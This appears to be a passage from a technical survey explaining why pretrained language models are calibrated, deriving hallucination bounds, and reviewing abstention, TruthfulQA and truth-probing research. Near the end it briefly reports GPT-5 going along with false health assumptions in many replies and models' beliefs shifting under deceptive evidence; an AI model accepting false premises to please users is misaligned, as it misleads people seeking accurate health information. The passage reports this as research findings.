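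Wang and colleagues did a similar test with checkpoints of the same model. They used an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers, unchanged, to predict whether later checkpoints would answer the same questions correctly. On TriviaQA, this borrowed confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for the later checkpoints' own confidence. Much of the AUROC of sampled agreement can therefore come from the same questions staying easy or hard across checkpoints.

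They then kept only the questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another incorrectly. Since both checkpoints answered the same question, its difficulty can't explain a difference in their confidence. Confidence based on agreement was higher for the correct answer in 63% to 68% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, so it loosely follows what the model has learned.

Fine-tuning the model to report its confidence, using labelled answers from the same checkpoints that were later tested, raised this figure to between 67% and 75%. The models evidently contained some information about their own knowledge that agreement between answers did not capture. But the fine-tuning lost most of its advantage when Wang and colleagues moved from trivia to biomedical questions.

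## Why next-word prediction produces calibration

Pre-training penalizes a model only for giving low probabilities to the words people wrote. It doesn't check whether a text is true or reward the model for stating its confidence correctly. Even so, when a base model is asked a short question repeatedly, it tends to give the same answer about as often as such answers are right. The leading explanation is that miscalibration raises the log loss, and training removes any excess loss that is easy to remove. Researchers have proved parts of this explanation and conjectured the rest.

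### What overconfidence costs

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log losses on the tokens add up to the log loss on the answer. We can therefore apply the log loss to whole answers instead of tokens.

Take a set of questions on which a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, counting all wordings, and suppose this answer is right 60% of the time. If we only distinguish the top answer from all others, the expected loss is

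−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats,

where a nat is the unit of log loss for natural logarithms. If the model gave its top answer 60% instead, the expected loss would be

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats.

Lowering the top answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the average loss by 0.023 nats per question, however many other answers there are. Sharing the freed 0.1 among the other answers in proportion to their probabilities multiplies each of those probabilities by 4/3. The loss then rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154, when the top answer is right, and falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288, when any other answer is right. Since the top answer is right 60% of the time, the average change is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288, or −0.023.

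The model can make this correction without learning anything about the subject. It only has to give its top answer 60% wherever it used to give 70%, without identifying which 40% of those answers are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same example and argue that such easy improvements should not remain after pre-training.

But the incentive shrinks quickly as the error gets smaller. A model that gives 62% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time would reduce its loss by only 0.0008 nats by correcting this. Its error is a fifth as large as in the first example, but the reduction is about 27 times smaller. The argument therefore supports approximate calibration much better than perfect calibration.

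### Why a low loss is not enough

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) restates a shorter argument. Minimizing the log loss is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. A model that matches the data gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the data, so it is calibrated if the training data represent the task.

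Real models don't reach this minimum. A small base model gets few SimpleQA questions right, so it is far from the best possible predictor, but it can still be well calibrated. An explanation of calibration therefore has to cover poor predictors too.

An explanation of calibration also has to account for cases where minimizing the loss fails to produce it. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve σ(ax + b) to the data. Half of the cases belong to class A, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half to class B, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. For x between −1 and 1, both classes are equally likely. Outside that range, x determines the class.

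The curve with the lowest log loss has b = 0 and a of about 1.45. At x = 0.9 it gives class B a probability of 79%, although the true probability is 50%. We could correct every forecast by relabelling those between 19% and 81% as 50%, lower ones as 0% and higher ones as 100%. But logistic regression can only shift and stretch its one curve, so it can't do this relabelling.

Błasiok and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They call a predictor locally optimal if no relabelling of its own forecasts would lower its expected loss. For any strictly proper loss, they show that perfect calibration and this kind of local optimality are equivalent. The proof has two halves:

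- Suppose the predictor is calibrated. Among the cases with forecast v, the event then happens with frequency v, and under a proper loss no other number does better than v.
- Suppose it is miscalibrated. Then replacing some forecast v with the frequency actually observed among those cases lowers the loss.

A locally optimal predictor can still be very inaccurate. For example, if half of a set of statements are true, a forecaster who gives every statement a 50% probability of being true is locally optimal.

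Unlike logistic regression, a neural network can relabel its own forecasts. A few extra layers are enough if the relabelling is reasonably smooth, meaning that similar forecasts get similar corrections. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect a large network to be nearly calibrated once training can no longer reduce the loss through such simple changes. They support this with a version of the theorem that covers approximate calibration and smooth relabelling, but their claim about how real networks train is heuristic.

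The condition concerns the loss on new data, whereas training lowers the loss on the training data. Developers trained older image classifiers, such as those Guo and colleagues found to be miscalibrated in 2017, until the networks fitted small datasets perfectly, which can make the networks overconfident on new images. Many language models are trained only once on each pre-training text, so the two losses are nearly the same. Nakkiran and colleagues also point out that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about the share of wrong labels, and often continue training while the loss on new images gets worse.

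### One threshold

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contains the simplest application to language models. The mathematics is short because it involves a single correction to the model's probabilities.

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the training distribution and p̂(x) the probability the model gives it. Some plausible texts contain errors, and |E| is the number of these. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. The miscalibration term is

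δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

If 70% of texts sampled from the model and 60% of texts from the training distribution fall in T, δ is 0.1. One can estimate both shares by sampling, without knowing which texts are true.

Now multiply the model's probability for every text in T by a factor s, and divide all the probabilities by their new total so that they again sum to 1. The expected loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(T) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) p̂(T)).

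The second term is the direct effect on texts in T, and the third comes from dividing by the new total. Differentiating at s = 1, where the model is unchanged, gives a slope of

p̂(T) − p(T),

which is δ apart from its sign. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so the model was not at a local minimum. With shares of 70% and 60%, the slope is 0.1 and the best factor is 9/14, or about 0.64. It brings the model's share down to 60% and saves 0.023 nats, exactly as in the first example.

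Kalai and colleagues conclude that δ should be small for any family of models flexible enough to approximate this rescaling. The earlier version of their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), stresses that the argument applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text with the log loss, not just to predicting one word at a time.

The result also holds for questions and answers. T then contains the question-answer pairs in which the model gives the answer a probability above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays in a fixed format, each question has 364 wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/364. The loss is an average over questions and the answers that the training distribution gives them. If the factor s is the same for every question, the slope of the loss is again p̂(T) − p(T).

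A small δ is a weak form of calibration, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, because none of its probabilities exceeds the threshold and T is empty. Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel underconfidence on others. This weak form is enough for their lower bound on hallucination, but it doesn't explain why answers given with 30% confidence are right 30% of the time and those given with 90% confidence 90% of the time.

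### A correction for every level of confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues close this gap by grouping answers by meaning and allowing a different correction at each level of confidence. For each question, let the confidence v be the total probability of the responses in the largest group. A correction multiplies the probability of every response in that group by e^τ(v), then rescales the probabilities of all responses to sum to 1. The function τ can assign any number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. For instance, setting τ(0.7) to −0.44 multiplies the group's probability by about 9/14, which lowers it from 70% to 60% after rescaling.

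Their Theorem 7 establishes that a model is perfectly calibrated in its top answers if and only if no correction of this kind lowers its expected loss. To see why, let c be 1 if the reference answer to a question is in the largest group and 0 if it isn't. As the correction is gradually switched on, the loss initially changes at the rate

E[τ(v) × (v − c)],

where E is the average over questions. In a calibrated model, v − c averages zero at every level of confidence, so this rate is zero whatever τ is. The loss is convex in the size of the correction, which means that its graph curves upward, so a larger correction can't help either. If the model is overconfident at some level, making τ negative there lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, making τ positive does.

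The result also extends to models that are only roughly calibrated. If a model's calibration error is ε, some correction to its predictions would reduce the log loss by at least 2ε² nats. For an error of 0.1, this is 0.02 nats, close to the 0.023 in the example.

The equivalence between calibration and loss in Theorem 7 is exact for any grouping of responses, even grouping them by whether they contain an even number of letters. The theorem therefore can't explain by itself why calibration appears for meanings. That also depends on which corrections a language model can easily make.

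### Predicting the answer before writing it

A language model can't directly lower the probability of all answers that mean 1867. It produces one token at a time, so it has to change the probabilities of individual tokens in such a way that the total comes out right. Nakkiran and colleagues work out the change in their Theorem 10. For each candidate token,

new probability ∝ old probability × [1 + (e^τ(v) − 1) × g],

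where g is the chance that the finished response will fall in the top group if the model writes this token next. The sign ∝ means that one rescales the results to sum to 1.

In the earlier Alaska question, with invented numbers, the model can begin its answer with "1867" (probability 0.40), "1868" (0.20) or "In" (0.40). After "In", it writes 1867 three times out of four. Its total confidence in 1867 is 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.70, and the aim is to lower it to 0.60.

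| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending with 1867 (g) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1867" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.34 |
| "In" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| "1868" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |

If the model begins with "In", the same formula lowers the probability that 1867 comes next from 0.75 to 0.66. The new total is 0.34 + 0.39 × 0.66, or 0.60.

Apart from the original token probabilities, the correction requires only v and g, which depend on what the model is going to write and not on the right answer. Theorem 10 shows that a small circuit added to the model can compute the corrected probabilities from these numbers. So a network that already has a good estimate of what it will answer needs little extra circuitry to adjust its confidence.

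For calibration to emerge, then, the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. This seems easy for a short factual question. The model may not have settled on whether to write "1867" or "In 1867", but the question largely determines how likely it is to give each year. It is much harder for the model to predict whether its response will have an even number of letters, so there is less reason to expect calibration when answers are grouped that way.

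### What is proved and what is conjectured

The full argument has three steps, and only one has a complete proof:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own answer distribution, the corrections are easy to learn. | Theorem 10 shows that they are easy to represent, which is weaker. |
| Pre-training leaves no easily learned correction that would lower the loss. | An assumption, with a proof of a related result. |
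| If no correction lowers the loss, the model is calibrated. | Theorem 7 proves this, and its converse. |

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves the related result in the middle row. Multicalibration means calibration within many groups of cases at once, here every sufficiently large group that a network with k nodes can pick out. The paper shows that a network with the lowest possible squared loss for its size n is approximately multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes.

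The proof again uses miscalibration to lower the loss. If a network of k nodes can detect miscalibration in a larger network, attaching it to the larger network can produce a slightly bigger network with lower loss. The squared loss lies between 0 and 1, and the best achievable loss never rises with size, so a small increase in size can bring a large improvement only a limited number of times. For k = 100 and a guaranteed calibration error of at most 0.1, there are at most 10,200 unlucky sizes at which the guarantee can fail.

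This result applies to the best network of a given size. It doesn't show that gradient descent, the step-by-step training method developers use, finds that network or another with the same property. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is the most important one in the argument.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order and carries a working memory forward. They consider tests that take a passage and the next k tokens and classify those tokens as real or generated by the model. If a test succeeds, reweighting the model's continuations according to the test's output lowers the next-token loss. They show that if a network of suitable size minimizes this loss, no test below a certain size can reliably distinguish its continuations from real ones.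 The required network size grows with k but not with the length of the document. Their bound on running time grows much faster, and they too assume that training finds the minimum.

Miscalibration could provide such a test. Suppose that on questions where the model's confidence is 70%, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. The test would check whether a given answer matches the model's top answer, which would be true of 70% of the model's answers and 60% of the real ones. But the test would have to compute the model's confidence, and the theorem only covers tests much smaller than the model. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on how much computation it takes to predict the model's answers. Nakkiran and colleagues arrive at the same condition.

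Cao and Vempala also give an example of something next-token prediction can't learn. A writer can easily produce texts that state the prime factors of a huge number, by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. But when the number comes before its factors in the text, a model would have to factor it to predict them, which is thought to be infeasible for large enough numbers. The model could still be calibrated by giving a small probability to each of many possible factors.

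### Testing the explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition directly by measuring how well models can predict their own answers. They gave the school maths problems of GSM8K to five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered in three styles, making 15 combinations of model and style: a bare answer, a full sentence, and chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning first.

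For each combination, they sampled 50 responses per question and reduced each one to its final answer. They then trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the model while its original weights stay fixed, to produce these final answers immediately from the question. The adapter's task was to give each answer, right or wrong, about as often as the original model did. On 2,000 questions held out of training, they measured the KL divergence between the adapter's predictions and the model's actual answers.

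The original model was well calibrated where the adapter predicted the answers well. Predictions were poor and calibration error was high for the chain-of-thought combinations and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences. This is good evidence for the theory, because the adapter was trained without using any correct answers, yet its success indicated which models would be calibrated. But there were only 15 combinations, from one model family and one dataset, and most of the contrast is between chain-of-thought and the other two styles. The small model's trouble with sentences is the most informative case because it involves no reasoning steps.

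Chain-of-thought also affected calibration in the wider evaluation. On both mathematics datasets, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately and underconfident when they reasoned first. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that after reasoning, the most common answer was almost always right, but often had only a weak plurality of the samples. Suppose 30 of 50 samples reach the correct answer and the other 20 make different mistakes. Confidence measured by agreement among the samples is 0.6, but it should be close to 1 if the most common answer is right on nearly every question like this.

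A correction that raised it would lower the loss, but according to the theory, pre-training doesn't find one because the model would have to predict its most likely final answer before doing the calculation. A model that could do that would have little need to write out the reasoning, so chain-of-thought is useful for the same reason that calibration is lost.

Another possible reason is the length of the generated text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared base models' log loss on human text with their entropy, which is their average log loss on text they generate themselves. In a calibrated model the two should be equal. They found that entropy per token rose as the generated text got longer, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. When a model generates, it continues its own text rather than the human text it continued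 in training, and small errors accumulate.

Cao and colleagues tested models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and fitted a curve to the results. The curve implies that making a model ten times as large would reduce its calibration error by only about 11% on Wikipedia passages and stories, but by half on programs.

Excess entropy is a form of underconfidence, so this drift could explain some of the chain-of-thought results. Reasoning makes an answer harder to predict and also puts many more generated tokens before it. The adapter experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but having a model write a long passage that doesn't affect its answer might.

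Cao and colleagues prove that adjusting each token's probability according to the expected entropy of the text that would follow it can remove the drift without raising the log loss. Like the correction in Theorem 10, this adjustment requires a forecast of how the text will turn out. They assume an accurate predictor of future entropy and describe the resulting procedure as impractical.

### What the explanation covers

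In all these arguments, an answer counts as right if it matches the one in the training text. If 80% of the passages that answer some question repeat a myth, the log loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 80%. Calibration about truth follows only where the text is mostly true, or at least where its errors are unrelated to the questions being asked. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore don't claim that models will be calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the answer options were lettered, a result the theory allows but does not predict.

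The theorems also require the test questions to come from the same distribution as the training data. Base models learn from more than trivia questions, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pre-training data are broad enough for models to behave as if they had trained on each dataset. To be calibrated on several datasets separately, a model must also be able to tell which one a question belongs to, which is easy for trivia and school maths. This suggests that a model should avoid errors such as underconfidence about history that offsets overconfidence about chemistry in the average, but only if it can recognize the subject and predict its own answers in it.

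This argument covers only the model's top answer. Giving the second and third most likely answers accurate probabilities as well would require a far larger family of corrections. Nakkiran and colleagues think that family is too large for a model to learn, so they don't expect full calibration to emerge.

The argument doesn't depend directly on model size. A small model can minimize the avoidable part of its loss by spreading its probability over many answers, which is consistent with calibration showing no trend with accuracy among base models that answered directly. Size may still matter indirectly, because a very small model can predict its own answers poorly, as the 0.5-billion-parameter model did when it answered in sentences.

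The theory that base models are calibrated because they minimize the log loss explains why inaccurate models can be calibrated, why calibration appears early in pre-training, and why it fails when models reason first. It also gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences, because that training doesn't use the log loss on text. But the adapter experiment compares finished models, so it shows only a correlation between predictable answers and calibration. A stronger test would follow one model through pre-training and check whether it becomes calibrated on each kind of question at about the time an adapter can first predict its answers.

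## Which errors a calibrated model still makes, and which fine-tuning can remove

A calibrated model can still be wrong very often, because calibration doesn't stop it from giving low-confidence answers. The errors have three main sources: the model picks its answers at random, it has seen too little text about some facts, and it has seen the same falsehood too many times about others. Fine-tuning can remove nearly all the errors from random picking. For rare facts, it can do little more than teach the model to withhold an answer. When a falsehood has been repeated too often, the model is more confident in it than in the truth.

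### Errors from random sampling

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and over many such questions each answer is right exactly that often. If the model samples, it gives the first answer 60% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases, and likewise for the others. Its accuracy is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

If the model always gave its top answer, it would be right 60% of the time. A biography with ten such claims would then contain 6 true ones on average, compared with 4.6 if the model sampled its answers.

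The accuracy gap between sampling and always giving the most probable answer depends on how the model spreads probability across answers. With two answers at 90% and 10%, sampling is right 82% of the time, eight points less than always giving the first. The gap is largest, at 25 points, when the top answer has 50% and many unlikely answers share the rest.

Closing this gap requires no new knowledge, because the model already assigns the better answer a higher probability. A developer can sample many answers to each question, take the most common one and fine-tune the model to give it every time, without checking which answers are true. Lowering the temperature to zero has a similar effect without any training, but the model then picks the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the most probable answer. Suppose the reply to the Alaska question begins with "1868" (probability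 0.35), "1867" (0.33) or "In" (0.32), and "In" always leads to 1867. The model writes 1868 at temperature zero, although 1867 has a total probability of 0.65.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 hard factual questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A randomly chosen answer was right 13.3% of the time, averaged over the models. The answer at temperature zero was right 21.2% of the time, and the sampled answer with the highest total probability was right 22.3% of the time. These models had been post-trained, but the arithmetic is the same.

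After the fix, agreement between sampled answers no longer indicates which answers are doubtful, because a model that always gives its top answer has 100% agreement on every question. Identifying doubtful answers then requires another method, such as P(True) or a probe.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts are so rare in the training text that the model has no good answer to pick. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model must then produce falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors.

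The proof relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about a person whose birthday is stated nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday. So if we read one more statement from the same source, there is about a 20% chance that it will be new to us. The share of statements that appear exactly once therefore estimates how much of the source is still unseen.

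A calibrated model has to match this. If 20% of new statements would concern unseen facts, the model must put about 20% of its probability on statements it hasn't seen. But it has no way to tell which of those are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20% falls on falsehoods. With n training documents, Kalai and Vempala show that, with a probability of at least 99%,

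hallucination rate ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

Here "miscalibration" compares how often the model generates statements with how often they occur in the source. The theorem makes the strong assumptions that every document contains at most one fact, that the documents are drawn independently from a source that never changes, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. An example is a post about who ate a tuna sandwich where, when and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model that writes such posts will make up about half of them.

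This version of the bound is useless for birthdays because there are 364 false birthdays for each true one, which makes the third term alone 300/364, or 0.82.

Kalai and colleagues repaired this and extended the result to questions and to models that can say "I don't know". They start from a different problem, which is to classify texts as valid or erroneous when half of them are real texts and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier here. It accepts a text if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

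error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ is the miscalibration at this threshold, which pre-training tends to make small.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of misclassification. In the first, the classifier accepts an error. The model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test. In the second, the classifier rejects a valid text because the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. If such texts make up 20% of the source, a calibrated model must also generate texts with probabilities this low 20% of the time. There are few valid texts to receive this 20%, and each gets at most 1/|E|, so most of it goes to errors.

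In other words, a model that can't recognize a true birthday can't reliably produce one either. For arbitrary facts, where the correct answer to each question is in effect a random draw, Kalai and colleagues get a bound from the singleton rate. This is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

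error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/K is only 0.005. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is 18% minus δ. It is also close to the best possible, since they describe an algorithm that is calibrated and has an error rate of about 20% in this case.

The error rate applies when questions are asked as often as they come up in the training text, where Einstein's birthday appears many times. People who mostly ask for the birthdays of obscure relatives should expect far more errors.

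Many facts fall outside the bound. Country capitals appear repeatedly in training text, so their singleton rate is near zero. A model can also learn the rules of arithmetic without seeing every sum. Publications tend to appear in several places too, such as indexes and authors' web pages, yet language models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. A better model or a database could remove such errors, but no model can work out an arbitrary birthday missing from its training text.

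*Innovation* (2026) relaxes one requirement of the argument. If any true statements are missing from the training data, a calibrated model must give some probability to unseen statements, and with high probability a fixed share of that probability falls on false ones.

### Why "I don't know" escapes the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and this doesn't contradict the theorem. Suppose the training text answers 90% of questions and abstains on 10%. The model abstains on 100%, so δ is 0.9. The singleton rate is at most 0.9, so the bound is zero or negative.

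Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the text does, and people usually write about things they know. Kalai and colleagues conclude in the earlier version of their paper that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their example of a model that doesn't hallucinate answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise says it doesn't know.

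They also conclude that a model without errors must be miscalibrated. Their measure of miscalibration, δ, concerns only what the model writes. A model could abstain on every obscure birthday and still have a well-calibrated P(True), its estimate of the probability that a proposed date is correct. Fine-tuning that removes all errors therefore has to break the match between the model's replies and ordinary text, but it doesn't have to damage every measure of confidence.

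### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how these quantities vary together. They first used bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 lists, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often facts repeated, and as the once-only share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

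The theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus miscalibration. Miscalibration also rose as facts got rarer, so a hallucination rate of 50% at the highest share need not violate the bound. Miao and Kearns use the bound as a guide to the direction of the effects and don't check it exactly.

They then made models miscalibrated on purpose by giving some training examples extra weight. In some cases, giving about 6% of the examples extra weight halved a bigram model's hallucination rate. They also fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about where it was before the repetition, but it would have kept improving without it.

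In the two GPT-2 models, by contrast, extra repetition late in training increased hallucinations, and repetition early in training reduced them by 8% to 10%. Repetition at both stages had little effect on any of the four models.

The reductions are also less useful than they look, because the hallucination test did not specify whom the models should write about. Repetition made them more likely to write about people they had learned well. When a user asks for a particular person's birthday, the model can't switch to someone it has learned better. It needs either new information, such as a document from a search engine, or a way to decline.

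### What abstention gains and costs

Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 40% confidence.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Answer only at 90% confidence | 45 | 5 | 50 |

Declining to answer the doubtful half of the questions cuts the error rate among the answers given from 35% to 10%. The model gives 30 fewer wrong answers and 20 fewer right ones, so declining is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. Tests that count only right answers give the model a lower score for declining.

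Abstention also needs discrimination. A model with 65% confidence in all 100 answers could only answer everything or nothing.

According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions in a Google test. It correctly answered 64.3% of those it attempted and 55.7% of all questions.

Kalai and colleagues measured this trade-off more directly on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They had a model answer each question twice, asked the same model whether the two answers were consistent, and replaced the reply with an abstention if they weren't. The figures below follow from the scores they report with and without a penalty for errors.

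| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 did best, with wrong answers falling by 30 percentage points and right answers by only 7. Comparing two samples is a very crude measure of confidence, yet it helped, so the models evidently had useful information about their own errors that their ordinary replies didn't reflect. However, between 9% and 20% of replies were still wrong after the check, because it can't catch a false answer that a model gives both times.

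### Falsehoods that people repeat

A model may repeat a false answer because people repeat it. In the earlier example, 80% of the passages repeat a myth, so the model gives it 80% confidence. Suppose the other 20% give the truth.

In this case, the remedies described so far make things worse or have no effect. Always giving the top answer reduces the chance of a true answer to zero, from the 20% that sampling would give. A rule to decline below 60% confidence doesn't stop the model from stating the myth, because its confidence in the myth is above that threshold. The model may be badly overconfident on myths and still be calibrated over a broad set of questions, because myths are a small part of that set.

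Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called such errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely under the training distribution. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Of these, 437 remained after they tested a larger set on the largest GPT-3 model and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly.

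The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, which inflates the model's score. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

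This is what one would expect if larger models imitate text better, but the wording of the questions might also explain it, because Lin and colleagues had picked many of them for having fooled a large model. To check, they tested questions with the same syntax that didn't involve misconceptions. Larger models did better than smaller ones on those, which favours imitation as the explanation.

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the benchmark's developers, reports that this trend has ended and that scores now seem to rise with size even in base models. On a new version of the test, which offers one true and one false answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so post-training evidently removes many of these errors.

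It is less clear why base models improved. They may have learned to distinguish contexts. Texts that ask whether a popular belief is true are often written to debunk it, so the right answer may be the likely continuation after such a question even if the myth is more common overall. If so, the models would repeat the myth when the context changes.

TruthfulQA scores need some caution. TurnTrout (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The new version was meant to fix this, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) still got 69% in *Judging by the Cover* with a classifier that used only six features of the answers, such as length, hedging words and the number of negations. The number of negations mattered most. The true answer to a question about a myth is often some form of "no",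 so a model can do fairly well by preferring denials.

Newer tests suggest that well-known myths are no longer the main problem. *MedRedFlag* (2026) used real health questions that contain a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of cases but also went along with it in 73%, so it must often have done both in the same reply, as it would if it told a patient that a treatment doesn't work and then explained how to take it.

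*The Facade of Truth* (2026) measured how strongly models believed false claims before and after reading deceptive evidence for them. GPT-5's belief scores started low and more than doubled after three rounds. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports a test in which 20% of chatbots' answers to health prompts were highly problematic and another 30% were somewhat problematic. Problematic answers were those that could plausibly lead people to ineffective treatment or harm. The test covers incomplete advice and false balance as well as myths, so it doesn't measure how much models imitate misconceptions.

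Post-training can make a model reject many myths, but someone has to identify the myths, through human ratings, trusted documents or a better judge. The model's confidence can't show which beliefs are myths unless something inside the model distinguishes what is true from what people say.

### Looking for truth in the activations

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to look for such a signal without labels. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then searched for a probe whose output was close to 1 for one statement and close to 0 for the other. Truth has this property, because exactly one of the statements is true.

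The consistency requirement narrows the search but can't single out truth, because popular belief also satisfies it. People who think that cracking knuckles causes arthritis also reject the claim that it doesn't, so a probe for "what most people would say" would pass the same test. So would a probe for any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has.

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested language models on statements labelled true or false, on subjects such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words. In large enough models, true and false statements separated along a direction in the activations, and probes trained on one subject often worked on another. Changing the activations along this direction could also make a model treat a false statement as true, which is good evidence that the direction affects what the model does. But the statements were uncontroversial,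 so almost everything true was also commonly believed, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't tell whether the direction represents truth or common belief.

Levinstein and Herrmann reported a more basic problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Neither the method of Burns and colleagues nor an earlier kind of labelled probe generalized in even simple ways. For example, labelled probes trained on plain statements did badly on negated ones.

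One way to separate truth from belief is to train and test probes on misconceptions, and TruthfulQA is the obvious source. Namjoo and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They trained probes on TruthfulQA answers, using the activations of nine small language models and text-embedding models, and tested them on 131 new pairs of answers about misconceptions. In these pairs, the false answer was longer, more hedged and more negative than the true one, as true answers usually are in TruthfulQA.

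Five of the nine probes scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the one for Llama-3.2-3B scored 27%. The change of style would not have affected a probe that tracked truth, so these had largely learned to recognize cautious denials.

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that did most to give the answer away, leaving 476 of 790, and retrained the probes. The retrained probes scored 45% to 73% on the same test. The best scores hint at a signal beyond style or popular belief. But the probes scored only 48% to 67% on 131 other pairs, which covered ordinary facts in a natural style, so they were weak detectors of truth in general. Larger models may contain a clearer signal. A fair test would train a probe on uncontroversial facts and apply it to myths, with true and false answers matched in style.

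### Measuring what models know but don't say

There is better evidence that models contain more knowledge of rare facts than they express. A probe that spots wrong answers doesn't establish this, because one can reject an answer without knowing the right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore define knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer to a question with every plausible incorrect one. Their measure, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

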